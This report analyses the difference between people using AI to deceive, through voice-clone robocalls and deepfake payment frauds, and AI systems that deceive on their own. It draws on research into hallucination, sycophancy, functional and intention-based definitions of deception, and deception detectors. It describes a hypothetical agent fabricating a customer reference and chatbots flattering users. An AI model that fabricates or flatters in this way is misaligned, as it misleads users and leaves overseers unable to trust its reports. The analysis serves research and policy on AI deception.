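# AI Used to Deceive and AI That Deceives: The Distinction and Its Consequences for Law and Safety Research

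## What deception means and where AI enters

Deception, in the ordinary sense, is intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Artificial intelligence (AI) can be involved in two ways. In deception by use of AI, a person uses an AI system to deceive someone, for instance by telephoning with a cloned voice. In deception by an AI system, the system misleads people though nobody asked it to, because a false statement let it finish a task or pass a test. Lawmakers and safety researchers mostly treat the two as separate problems. Whether they are right depends on what deception is, how these systems work, and how much of a system's behaviour traces back to the people who built and ran it.

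### Deception and its neighbours

In the traditional philosophical definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes is false, and that is in fact false. The dictionary definition, to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad. As James Edwin Mahon points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), it would make a deceiver of a white object that looks red in a certain light. An attempt to deceive counts as deception only if the other person comes to believe the falsehood.

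Lying differs from deception in that it requires a statement but does not have to succeed. A liar makes a statement he believes to be false so that the hearer will believe it. An unmarried man who wears a wedding ring can deceive people without saying anything. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive them about where the man was. A person can also deceive by telling the truth. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past fortnight. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she has not seen him, when in fact she went out with him last night.

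A person can also cause a false belief through an honest mistake. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is no philosophy talk on Friday because she wrongly believes this, and Paul believes her. Many philosophers would say that she misled him without deciding to, and so did not deceive him, since they use "deceive" only for intentional cases. A few allow unintentional deception. Researchers have the same disagreement about machines. Some want a definition of deception that requires intention, while others want a functional one, based only on what the behaviour does and what purpose it serves.

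Suppose Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is dangerous. It is hard to classify this as either a lie or an honest mistake. Michael doesn't believe his claim is false, because he has no belief about the bridge's condition. The philosopher Thomas Carson's version of the definition covers him, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. This matters for AI because it is often hard to say that a machine's output has any belief behind it.

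Persuasion and manipulation are wider categories that overlap with deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. If he gives her good reasons, he is persuading her rationally. If he nags her, or makes her feel guilty until she gives in, most people would call it manipulation, but she may end up with no false belief. If he exaggerates the advantages of what he wants and she believes him, he has both manipulated and deceived her.

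Writers on AI define these terms a little differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI by more than 100 experts, defines manipulation as influence without the target's "full awareness or understanding". That seems to exclude nagging, because the target notices it. The report defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal, and does not include the word "intentionally" in the definition.

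### The systems and the people around them

A language model is a program that produces text, and its developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In the first stage, the model predicts how passages from an enormous collection of documents continue. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. The next stage is training by reward, or reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. "Reward" is a technical term here and does not imply pleasure or desire. This training strengthens whatever scores well, so if the graders cannot tell a false answer from a true one, it will also strengthen false answers that look good.

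A company that builds a service on a model usually writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before a user types anything. A furniture shop might instruct its assistant to be brief and to discuss only furniture. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a set of files, so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. An agent can submit a false statement to a third party itself, whereas a chatbot's false statement stays on the screen until somebody acts on it.

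Other models produce images, audio and video. Synthetic media is images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real or realistic person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic, though the wording of the definition varies between laws.

The rest of this report refers to four parties. The developer builds the model, the deployer uses it in a service, as the furniture shop does, and the user gives it a task. One company can fill all three roles, and the developer often runs the best-known service itself. The fourth party is the deceived person, who may be the user (such as a customer whom the shop's chatbot misinforms about refunds) or someone who has never used the system.

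### Invented answers

Chatbots also produce falsehoods that nobody intended, which researchers call hallucinations or confabulations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

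The first part of their explanation is that a birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts, and a fact that appears only once in the training text is hard to learn. They prove, roughly, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The second part is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

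Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in an exam. The comparison is helpful but somewhat overstates the model's sophistication. A bluffing student hopes the examiner will believe him, whereas the statistical argument does not depend on the model representing an examiner.

The traditional definition of deception requires intent, so it excludes answers that a model invents without any intent to mislead. Researchers who define deception without reference to intent disagree about whether invented answers count. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from deception and describes three steps. A model may invent a citation because it lacks the real one, which is an error. The invented citation may happen to please the user, but it is still an error. Such falsehoods count as deception only when the model produces them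 consistently, does so more often when they bring an advantage, and has a real effect on what people believe and do. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts hallucination as "behavioral deception", the low end of a scale whose high end is a falsehood selected because it advances some objective.

Neither line is sharp. If Kalai and colleagues are right, confident guessing is a habit that scoring has rewarded, so even a plain error is slightly strategic. Still, it is useful to keep the categories apart because the same false statement can have different causes that need different remedies. Shi and colleagues imagine a chatbot that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may simply lack the facts. It may have the facts but agree with what the user seems to think, because training rewarded agreement.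 Or it may be serving an objective that the false belief advances, such as keeping the user engaged. Better data helps with ignorance but does little about an objective. An invented answer is best treated as an error until there is evidence that the falsehood served a purpose.

### Two cases and four questions

Here are two invented cases. In the first, a fraudster collects recordings of a company director's speeches and uses a model to clone the voice. He phones an accounts clerk and, in the director's voice, asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier, which the clerk makes.

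In the second case, an office manager tells an AI agent to get her firm's supplier form approved by a large client. The form asks for a reference from a previous customer, but the firm has none on file. The agent makes up a customer, writes a warm paragraph in that customer's name and submits the form, which the client approves. Nobody had asked for a false reference, and the manager finds out a month later.

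Each case leaves someone with a false belief and a loss or a risk that follows from it. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Who wanted the false belief?
2. Who chose to mislead?
3. Who can be held to account?
4. What would have prevented it?

The answers are easy to find for the telephone call. The fraudster wanted the clerk to believe that the director was on the line, and he chose to cause that belief. Courts already have ways to deal with him if the police can find him, although there is also the question of why the cloning service let a stranger copy the director's voice. None of this requires a theory of what happens inside a model.

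In the form example, wanting and choosing are separate. The manager wanted approval. She did not want the client to believe in a customer who doesn't exist, and neither did anyone else, unless we credit the agent with wishes. Yet the agent's output contained an invented reference when it could have contained an empty field or a message to the manager that she had no reference to give. The model's training and her instruction together produced that result. Whether the agent "chose" it is disputed.

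The agent may also have merely hallucinated, producing a plausible reference where one was expected. Running the task many times could help test this, with the reference necessary for approval in half of the runs and irrelevant to it in the rest. If the agent invents references mostly when approval depends on them, ignorance is a poor explanation.

The best argument against drawing the distinction at all concerns accountability. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) borrow the media scholar Simone Natale's concept of "banal" deception. People form false beliefs even though the system has no motive, because its designers have arranged the setting so that users' own mental shortcuts mislead them. On this view, asking what the system was trying to achieve draws attention away from the company that sold it.

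Zhan and colleagues also surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. The participants held developers and hosting platforms responsible for deceptive answers, and users to a lesser extent. These are opinions, and they bear only loosely on deception because the most common complaints were about oversimplified (54%) and outdated (42%) answers, which few people would ordinarily call deceit.

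A phone call could have prevented both deceptions. The clerk could have rung the director back on a known number, and the client could have rung the customer. Remedies applied closer to where the deception starts don't carry over from one case to the other. A label saying that AI made the recording might have warned the clerk, but the same label on the form, though accurate, would have left the reference false. Retraining the agent to report a missing reference would not have stopped the fraudster, whose voice model worked as its makers intended.

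### Early statements of the distinction

In *AI Deception*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2020, Heather Roff, then an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguished AI used to deceive from AI that deceives. Most discussion at the time was about fooling AI systems, or about people fooling each other with deepfakes. Roff asked what happens when the deceit comes from "the AI agent's own learned behavior" and no human intends it.

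Roff saw that the answer depended on intent. To intend to deceive, an agent needs a theory of mind, meaning some grasp of what others believe and want. If deception requires such intent, one could say that AI systems of the day deceived only as tools of people who had it. If it doesn't, those systems could already deceive in many ways, by withholding information as well as by giving false information. Her most everyday example was a badly specified tax assistant that leaves income off a return to reduce the chance that its owner will owe money. It's a good example partly because it isn't clear-cut. No one asked for the omission, but the taxpayer gains from it.

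Three years later, in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) listed chatbots' confabulations and malicious actors' deepfakes as two sources of false information. They wrote that neither involves an AI "systematically manipulating other agents". They distinguished these from what they called learned deception, in which a system regularly produces false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. They left open whether the system has beliefs or goals.

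Researchers now commonly make this separation. Shi and colleagues exclude deepfakes from their classification, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes risks from malicious use, where someone intends harm, from risks from malfunctions, where a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. The agent with the form fits the second group only if the manager intended it to be honest as well as to get approval.

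Park and colleagues thought the two problems overlap in practice. They included fraud and election tampering among the dangers of learned deception, since a model that has learned in training to deceive well is also a better tool for anyone who wants to deceive.

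## When a person uses AI to deceive

A person uses AI to deceive when they want somebody to have a false belief, choose to mislead in order to produce it, and would have used some other means if the AI system had not been available. The first two conditions make the person the deceiver. The third makes the system a tool, because the person would have pursued the plan without it. The fraudster with the cloned voice easily meets all three conditions, since a good mimic might also have fooled the clerk. Real cases are less clear-cut, and one of the best documented comes from an American election.

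### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, decided to send New Hampshire Democrats a fake recorded telephone message from President Biden. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, later reconstructed the scheme from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 am on Saturday 20 January he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician who was skilled with AI software. The magician used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning service and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

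The message urged voters to "save" their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. Kramer also made the calls appear to come from the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. On the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before the primary, a firm called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls. With Kramer's permission, the firm had added a closing sentence that told people to ring the same number to stop further calls. Some did, and the former chair had to leave dinner to deal with it. Kramer admitted his part only in late February, three days after the magician went public.

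By then the FCC had already ruled, on 8 February 2024, that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. In September it fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, which forbids sending false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. A breach of that law doesn't depend on the call's content, so Kramer could have broken it using his own voice. The FCC started at $1,000 a call, doubled that because it considered the conduct egregious, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked.

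In the criminal case, however, a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges in June 2025, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported that the defence called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. The defence also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there. Neither argument depends on whether Kramer intended to deceive people.

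Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued Kramer. He never appeared, so the court took their factual allegations as true. A magistrate judge explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that his acquittal did not bar the civil claims, because they fell under different statutes and required a lower standard of proof. In November 2025 the district judge awarded each voter $7,500 and banned Kramer from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer refuses to pay the damages or the fine.

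### Testing the conditions

Kramer testified that he had wanted to give the country a wake-up call about AI. If that is true, the false belief was a means and not his goal, but he still needed it, because the fake Biden had to fool people in order to alarm them. The first condition therefore has to include false beliefs that a person wants to create only as a step towards something else. Most fraud is like this. The fraudster on the telephone wants money, and he needs the clerk to believe him only until it arrives.

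The condition also concerns what the person intends, even if he fails. The three voters who sued had all realised that the caller was not Biden, and they all voted, so in the ordinary sense Kramer tried to deceive them and failed. They still won because the statutes they relied on cover artificial voices, false caller identities and attempts to intimidate voters, whether or not anyone is deceived. The FCC likewise had to show that Kramer intended to defraud, but not that anyone had acted on the message.

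The second condition, choosing to mislead, separates Kramer from the people who helped him. By his account, the magician didn't know what the recording was for and the calling firm knew nothing of the plan. If so, they contributed to the deception without choosing to mislead anyone, though they may still have been careless. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle with the FCC and promised to check its customers more thoroughly.

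The third condition is the weakest. The FCC wrote that generative AI and false caller ID "made it possible" for Kramer to achieve his aims. If he wanted to keep voters at home, that overstates AI's role, since a human impressionist could have read the script. But Kramer's own explanation, that he wanted to show how dangerous AI is, does not fit the condition. If that was his aim, an impressionist would have been no use to him, and without voice cloning he would have had no reason to call anyone. Yet his calls would still count as using AI to deceive. The same is true of someone who tries fraud only because cloning has made it easy.

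So the first two conditions form the definition, and the third is better treated as a common feature. The third still matters for prevention. When it holds, blocking the tool mostly pushes the deceiver towards another one, and payment fraudsters have many to choose from. In April 2026 a jury in Ohio convicted three people over an international scheme based on hacked emails, which had taken about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio's *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+ Victims* (2026). The Algemeiner's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* reports that prosecutors accused four people of costing five European companies about $10 million with fake email accounts and forged documents. When the condition doesn't hold, as with the opportunist, keeping the tool out of reach would prevent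 the deception.

### What the machine adds

AI can help a deceiver imitate a particular person convincingly, lower the cost per victim, and tailor conversations to each victim. The evidence is strongest for imitation.

In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received an email invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. It seemed to come from the chief financial officer at the company's British head office. Police said that everyone else on the call was fake, and that the fraudsters had made the fakes from video and audio on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about £20 million). The engineering company Arup later confirmed that it was the victim (South China Morning Post, *UK multinational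 Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*).

Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a minister's written reply to the legislature, explains that the video of the fake executives was pre-recorded and that nobody on it interacted with the employee. The "CFO" could not have answered a question. The fraudster gave an instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment orders by instant message. He and any accomplices had also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff to make the story more credible, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. A police superintendent quoted in The Guardian (2024) attributed the transfers to the resemblance between the people on the call and the real ones. Like a forged signature, the likeness seems to have established who was asking, and ordinary messages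 were then enough to obtain the payments.

Such cases were still rare. The Hong Kong Government reported that police had counted three deepfake frauds between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. In one case other than Arup's, a gang allegedly used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans under stolen identities. The sum was a thousandth of Arup's loss.

The robocall is the better example of low cost per victim. Kramer said he had paid $500 to distribute the calls, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC fines consultant $6 million for AI-generated Biden robocalls*. With the magician's $150, that comes to about seven cents a call. The calls were cheap mostly because of automated calling, an older technology that doesn't depend on AI. AI lowered the cost of imitating the president's voice, which took the magician a little over an hour.

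Neither of these cases involved a machine that could hold a conversation, and people allegedly also did the talking in a larger scheme that US prosecutors made public in November 2026. The indictment accuses three men of taking about $129 million from companies around the world between 2024 and 2026. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one approach, which began with an email to an employee of a New York investment bank. The email was written as though from the chief executive and included a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. In other approaches, the chief executive's voice or face was an AI fake, according to *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (Information Age, 2026), whose title gives the sum in Australian dollars. But the lawyer was allegedly one of the three men, working from a script that discouraged victims from talking to their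 colleagues. The men are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the charges.

In *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a September 2026 case in which nearly €100 million was lost after a bank chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. If a model can keep up that kind of exchange, fraudsters no longer have to pay a convincing person to do the talking. That would probably matter more than more realistic fake faces, because fraudsters could give thousands of people the attention that only a rich target now justifies.

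### Whether people can hear the difference

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) tested 47 native English speakers from the United States in December 2025. Each listened to 20 clips with background noise mixed in. Five were real, five were wholly synthetic, and ten were real speech with synthetic passages spliced in. The listeners marked whatever sounded fake, with no time limit. The researchers then cut the clips into 0.2-second windows and checked each against the marks. Listeners were right about 96.4% of the windows in real clips, 8.3% in wholly synthetic clips, and 55.8% overall.

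Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% as below chance, but it depends heavily on the scoring. An unmarked window counted as a judgement that the speech was real, so someone who marked nothing would have scored 100% on real speech and zero on fake. Someone who flagged two suspicious seconds of a wholly synthetic clip would also have scored badly on it, though two suspicious seconds on an actual phone call might be enough to make them hang up. When the researchers combined the marks into a majority verdict on each clip, all five wholly synthetic clips were classed as partly synthetic rather than real.

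A fairer measure is the error rate at the point where misses and false alarms are equally common. That rate was 41%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the listeners could tell real from synthetic speech slightly better than chance. They were also overconfident. Their average confidence was 71.5%, while the majority verdict was right for 12 of the 20 clips.

Erscoi and Kinnunen warned some listeners that a malicious actor was targeting the platform and told the others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. Neither the warning nor a label vouching for the source, attached at random to about half the clips, made a reliable difference to accuracy. Listeners did rate the synthetic voices lower for quality, so they seem to have noticed a difference without concluding that the voices were synthetic.

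A clerk could do better or worse than the listeners did. The listeners knew that some of the clips might be fake, while a busy clerk answering the phone has no such warning. But the clerk may know the director's voice well, and the voices in the test presumably belonged to strangers.

### The liar's dividend

If people can't tell a fake recording from a real one, a politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake. This is an example of the liar's dividend, which *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) defines as public figures exploiting uncertainty about synthetic media to escape accountability or deny authentic evidence. The paper distinguishes it from "evidentiary erosion", a slower process in which authentic recordings of all kinds become easier to dismiss.

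Both are plausible, but Gazis and colleagues argue for them without measuring either. The listening test gives weak but reassuring evidence about erosion. Even while hunting for fakes, people wrongly marked only 3.6% of the windows in real clips as fake. In the spliced clips they wrongly marked 11.4% of the real windows, so a fake passage may make listeners suspect the real speech around it, though some of this could be imprecise marking. Neither figure tests the dividend, which depends on someone with a stake in the matter making a denial to an audience that may well want to believe it.

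The liar's dividend also fits the definition awkwardly. A politician who dismisses a real recording as AI-generated wants to create a false belief and chooses to mislead, but doesn't use an AI system. The lie works because people know that AI can fake recordings. Safeguards on a voice-cloning service can't stop a person from lying about a recording that the service never made.

### A chatbot that improvises, a parody and a sexual fake

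Suppose a fraudster sets up a chatbot on a dating site and instructs it to win people's trust and then get money out of them. It tells one man about a sick daughter and another about a suitcase stuck in customs. The fraudster didn't write these lies and may never read them, but he wanted to mislead people and set up the chatbot to do it. He is using AI to deceive them, just as he would be deceiving them if he hired a smooth talker and told him to say whatever worked.

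The New Hampshire case offers a near parallel. Voice Broadcasting supplied the last sentence of the robocall, and the FCC counted the false offer in that sentence among Kramer's own misrepresentations. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire also held Kramer liable for the calls, though he had dialled none of them, because a caller is responsible for what his agents do. The parallel is imperfect because Kramer had approved the extra sentence, and because the voters could also sue Voice Broadcasting, as they did, but could not have sued a chatbot.

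When a fraudster's chatbot improvises a lie, the lie still counts as the fraudster's use of AI to deceive if it serves the deception he ordered. If the chatbot reported to him that a victim had promised to pay, when nobody had, that falsehood would not serve his plan. It might count as deception by the AI system, with the fraudster as the victim. A chatbot's lies are harder to classify when its owner is honest, asks only for sales and leaves the method open.

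Labelled satire fails the first condition. Palmer (2026) recalls in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* that early deepfakes were often jokes or pranks in which celebrities or politicians said ridiculous things. The maker of a clearly labelled parody wants the audience to laugh at a politician, and the joke is usually better if they know the politician never said it. A prankster does want the audience to believe something false, if only for a minute. If a stranger removes the label from a parody and reposts the same video as news, the stranger is the deceiver.

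Researchers disagree about whether a deepfake has to be deceptive in purpose. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort the definitions in 826 academic publications from 2017 to 2025, partly by whether they assumed a deceptive purpose, and found wide variation. Work from 2017 to 2019 mostly treated deepfakes as a threat, while work from 2022 onwards increasingly recognised beneficial uses, for example in healthcare and education. The definition in Gazis and colleagues mentions only the false impression that the media can give, not its purpose. This seems more useful, because one can call a video a deepfake without knowing what its maker wanted. But under this definition, calling something a deepfake doesn't show that anyone used it to deceive.

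Sexual deepfakes can do serious harm without deceiving anyone. Erscoi and Kinnunen note that people coined the word "deepfake" in the mid-2010s for pornographic fakes of people who had not consented. Even when viewers know that such an image is fake, it wrongs the person it shows, because someone has made a sexual display of her without her consent. Hong Kong's law reflects this. It is an offence to publish intimate images without consent, or to threaten to, and the Hong Kong Government says that this includes images altered with AI.

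Blackmail with such images can involve deception, but it doesn't have to. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* concerns reports that blackmailers sent legislators in Hong Kong and Macao apparently faked pornographic pictures showing the legislators' own faces. The legislators could hardly have believed the pictures were real. The threat may have been that voters would believe them, or only that their circulation would be humiliating. A law against deceptive media would not cover the threat if it relied only on humiliation.

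## Whether an AI system can itself deceive

The agent that invented a reference for the supplier form left the client with a false belief that no person had wanted. A short argument concludes that the agent still did not deceive anyone:

1. Deception requires an intention to cause a false belief.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. Therefore AI systems do not deceive.

The argument is valid, and both premises are plausible. Suppose a teacher tells beginners that electrons circle the nucleus like planets. Nobody would call this deception if she is giving them a rough picture to build on, but it is deception if she wants them to fail an exam. Her words and the students' false beliefs are the same in both cases, so the difference seems to lie in her intention.

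As for the second premise, it is hard to say where an intention would be in a program that continues text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds write in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that it makes little sense to speak of a chatbot's beliefs or intentions "in a literal sense". If they are right and deception requires intention, the invented reference was either a malfunction or some person's deception.

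### Deception without intention

One reply is to define deception without intention. Park and colleagues require only the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes coincidences, and the outcome can be whatever training has optimised the system to achieve. They argue that what matters for managing risk is whether we would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

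Chen and colleagues give a more detailed definition that draws on biologists' work on animal signals. At a certain time a signaller sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The action benefits the signaller, or could.
- The action is reasonable given the receiver's belief.
- The receiver's belief does not match the signaller's own.

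Time is part of the definition because a deception can build up over many messages.

A bird mistakes a moth with bark-like wings for bark and flies on. The bird's response is reasonable given what it sees, and it benefits the moth. The third condition is hard to apply here because it compares the bird's belief with the moth's, and a moth probably has no relevant belief. Chen and colleagues say that their definition applies whether or not a system has anything like mental states, but this condition seems to require one. Elsewhere they require only that the signal systematically induce false beliefs, change the receiver's behaviour and benefit the sender. The moth meets that version, and it also meets Park and colleagues' definition if evolution's shaping of the wings counts as pursuing an outcome.

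Suppose a weather app has a faulty data feed and keeps forecasting sunshine on wet days. It misleads people, but it doesn't deceive them under either definition, because its developer designed it to be accurate and the errors bring it no advantage. Suppose instead that the developer trained the app to maximise how often people open it, and it came to overstate the chance of storms because worried people check more often. It would then deceive under Park and colleagues' definition. It would also deceive under Chen and colleagues' definition, most clearly if it still calculates an accurate forecast internally and displays a different one. A user can't tell from a single wrong forecast whether the app is faulty or deceptive.

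Finally, a chatbot might tell a man that his weak business plan is brilliant, because agreeable answers scored well in training. Both groups of researchers count such flattery, which they call sycophancy, as deception because it happens regularly, leaves users with false beliefs and earns approval. Under the traditional definition, it is deception only if the chatbot intends the man to believe the praise, and the flattery alone doesn't show that it does.

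The functional definitions also exclude some cases that most people would call deception. A lie told only once, for example, isn't systematic. The requirement that the signaller benefit is awkward for the supplier form, because the approval benefited the office manager, and the agent benefits only if we count finishing a task as a gain for it. But Chen and colleagues' conditions are wider than the traditional definition in one way, since they don't require the receiver's belief to be false. Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally told his interrogators the truth, would count as deceiving them if sending them to the wrong place could have benefited him.

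Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from research on animals that helps to sort these cases. At the bottom is the stick insect, which cannot stop its body from misleading predators. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go and play in the garden. At the top is a poker player who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. The dog's owner can test where it belongs on the scale by looking plainly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining anyway, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

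Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve the term "strategic deception" for the top of the scale. They exclude flattery, partly because developers can measure it from behaviour and train against it, whereas a strategic deceiver might try to evade measurement. I would place the flattering chatbot at the same level as the dog until someone shows that it takes account of what the user believes.

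*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a machine that plainly isn't deceptive but looks as if it is. It tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This combination is not a plan to deceive, though it reads like one, because the second toss does not depend on the first. Weighting the coins would make the combination more common, but the tosses would still be independent, so it would still not be a plan.

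Shkolnikov concludes that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system produced a particular output. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, likewise argues that behavioural definitions don't consistently separate deception from error. These criticisms seem right, and they limit what we gain by dropping the first premise. A functional definition is good enough for deciding whether to trust a chatbot with business advice, but not for determining whether the system produced a falsehood because it would mislead.

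### An intention that behaviour can reveal

The other reply is to define "intention" in a way that researchers can test on a machine. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who waters her plants, which makes them grow. She wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so when she does, she intends them to grow. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would suit it just as well, if that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

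This test separates intended results from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would want it just as much if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it. Means also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

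*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this idea to a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The signaller knows its type, but its opponent doesn't. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

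Suppose the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only when it sees a retreat. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone. An opponent who sees a defence is facing a strong signaller nine times out of ten, so it does best to hold back. The signaller's expected scores are as follows:

| Signaller's policy | Opponent attacks after a retreat | Opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|
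| Always defend | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 |

Bluffing when weak therefore gains the signaller a tenth of a point on average. But if it were certain that no attack would come, the signaller would do better to be honest, so by the test it intends its bluff to prevent an attack.

Sahbane and colleagues also define belief by behaviour. A player believes a statement if it acts as it would after seeing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. On this account, the signaller deceives the opponent if it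 intentionally causes the opponent's decision while the opponent has a false belief that the signaller doesn't share. We can tell that the bluffing signaller meets this definition without knowing whether it is conscious.

The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. Oddly, it still counts as a deceiver, because the definition requires only that it not believe the falsehood. Carson's definition treats Michael, who vouched for the bridge without knowing its condition, the same way.

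The payoffs also give a sensible result for a signaller that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak. It has only two fixed policies, always defending and always retreating. Even with no risk of attack, always defending would score 2.9, while always retreating would score 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. The signaller would therefore defend anyway, so by the test it does not intend to prevent an attack. The bluffer deceives and this signaller does not, even though both make the same moves and leave the opponent with the same false belief.

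The definition is also too loose because its three conditions don't require the signaller to have caused the false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts the price of umbrellas to attract a customer, and the customer buys one because a newspaper has wrongly forecast rain. The shopkeeper intentionally caused the purchase and has no view about the weather, so he meets the conditions, but he hasn't deceived anyone.

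The intention test is harder to apply to a language model than to a game. Ward and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 that the user might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. It replied that the user should call the emergency number and not try to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

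But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, taken at face value, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Researchers can usually make an outcome certain for a chatbot only by telling it that the outcome is certain, and the added words may change its answer for other reasons.

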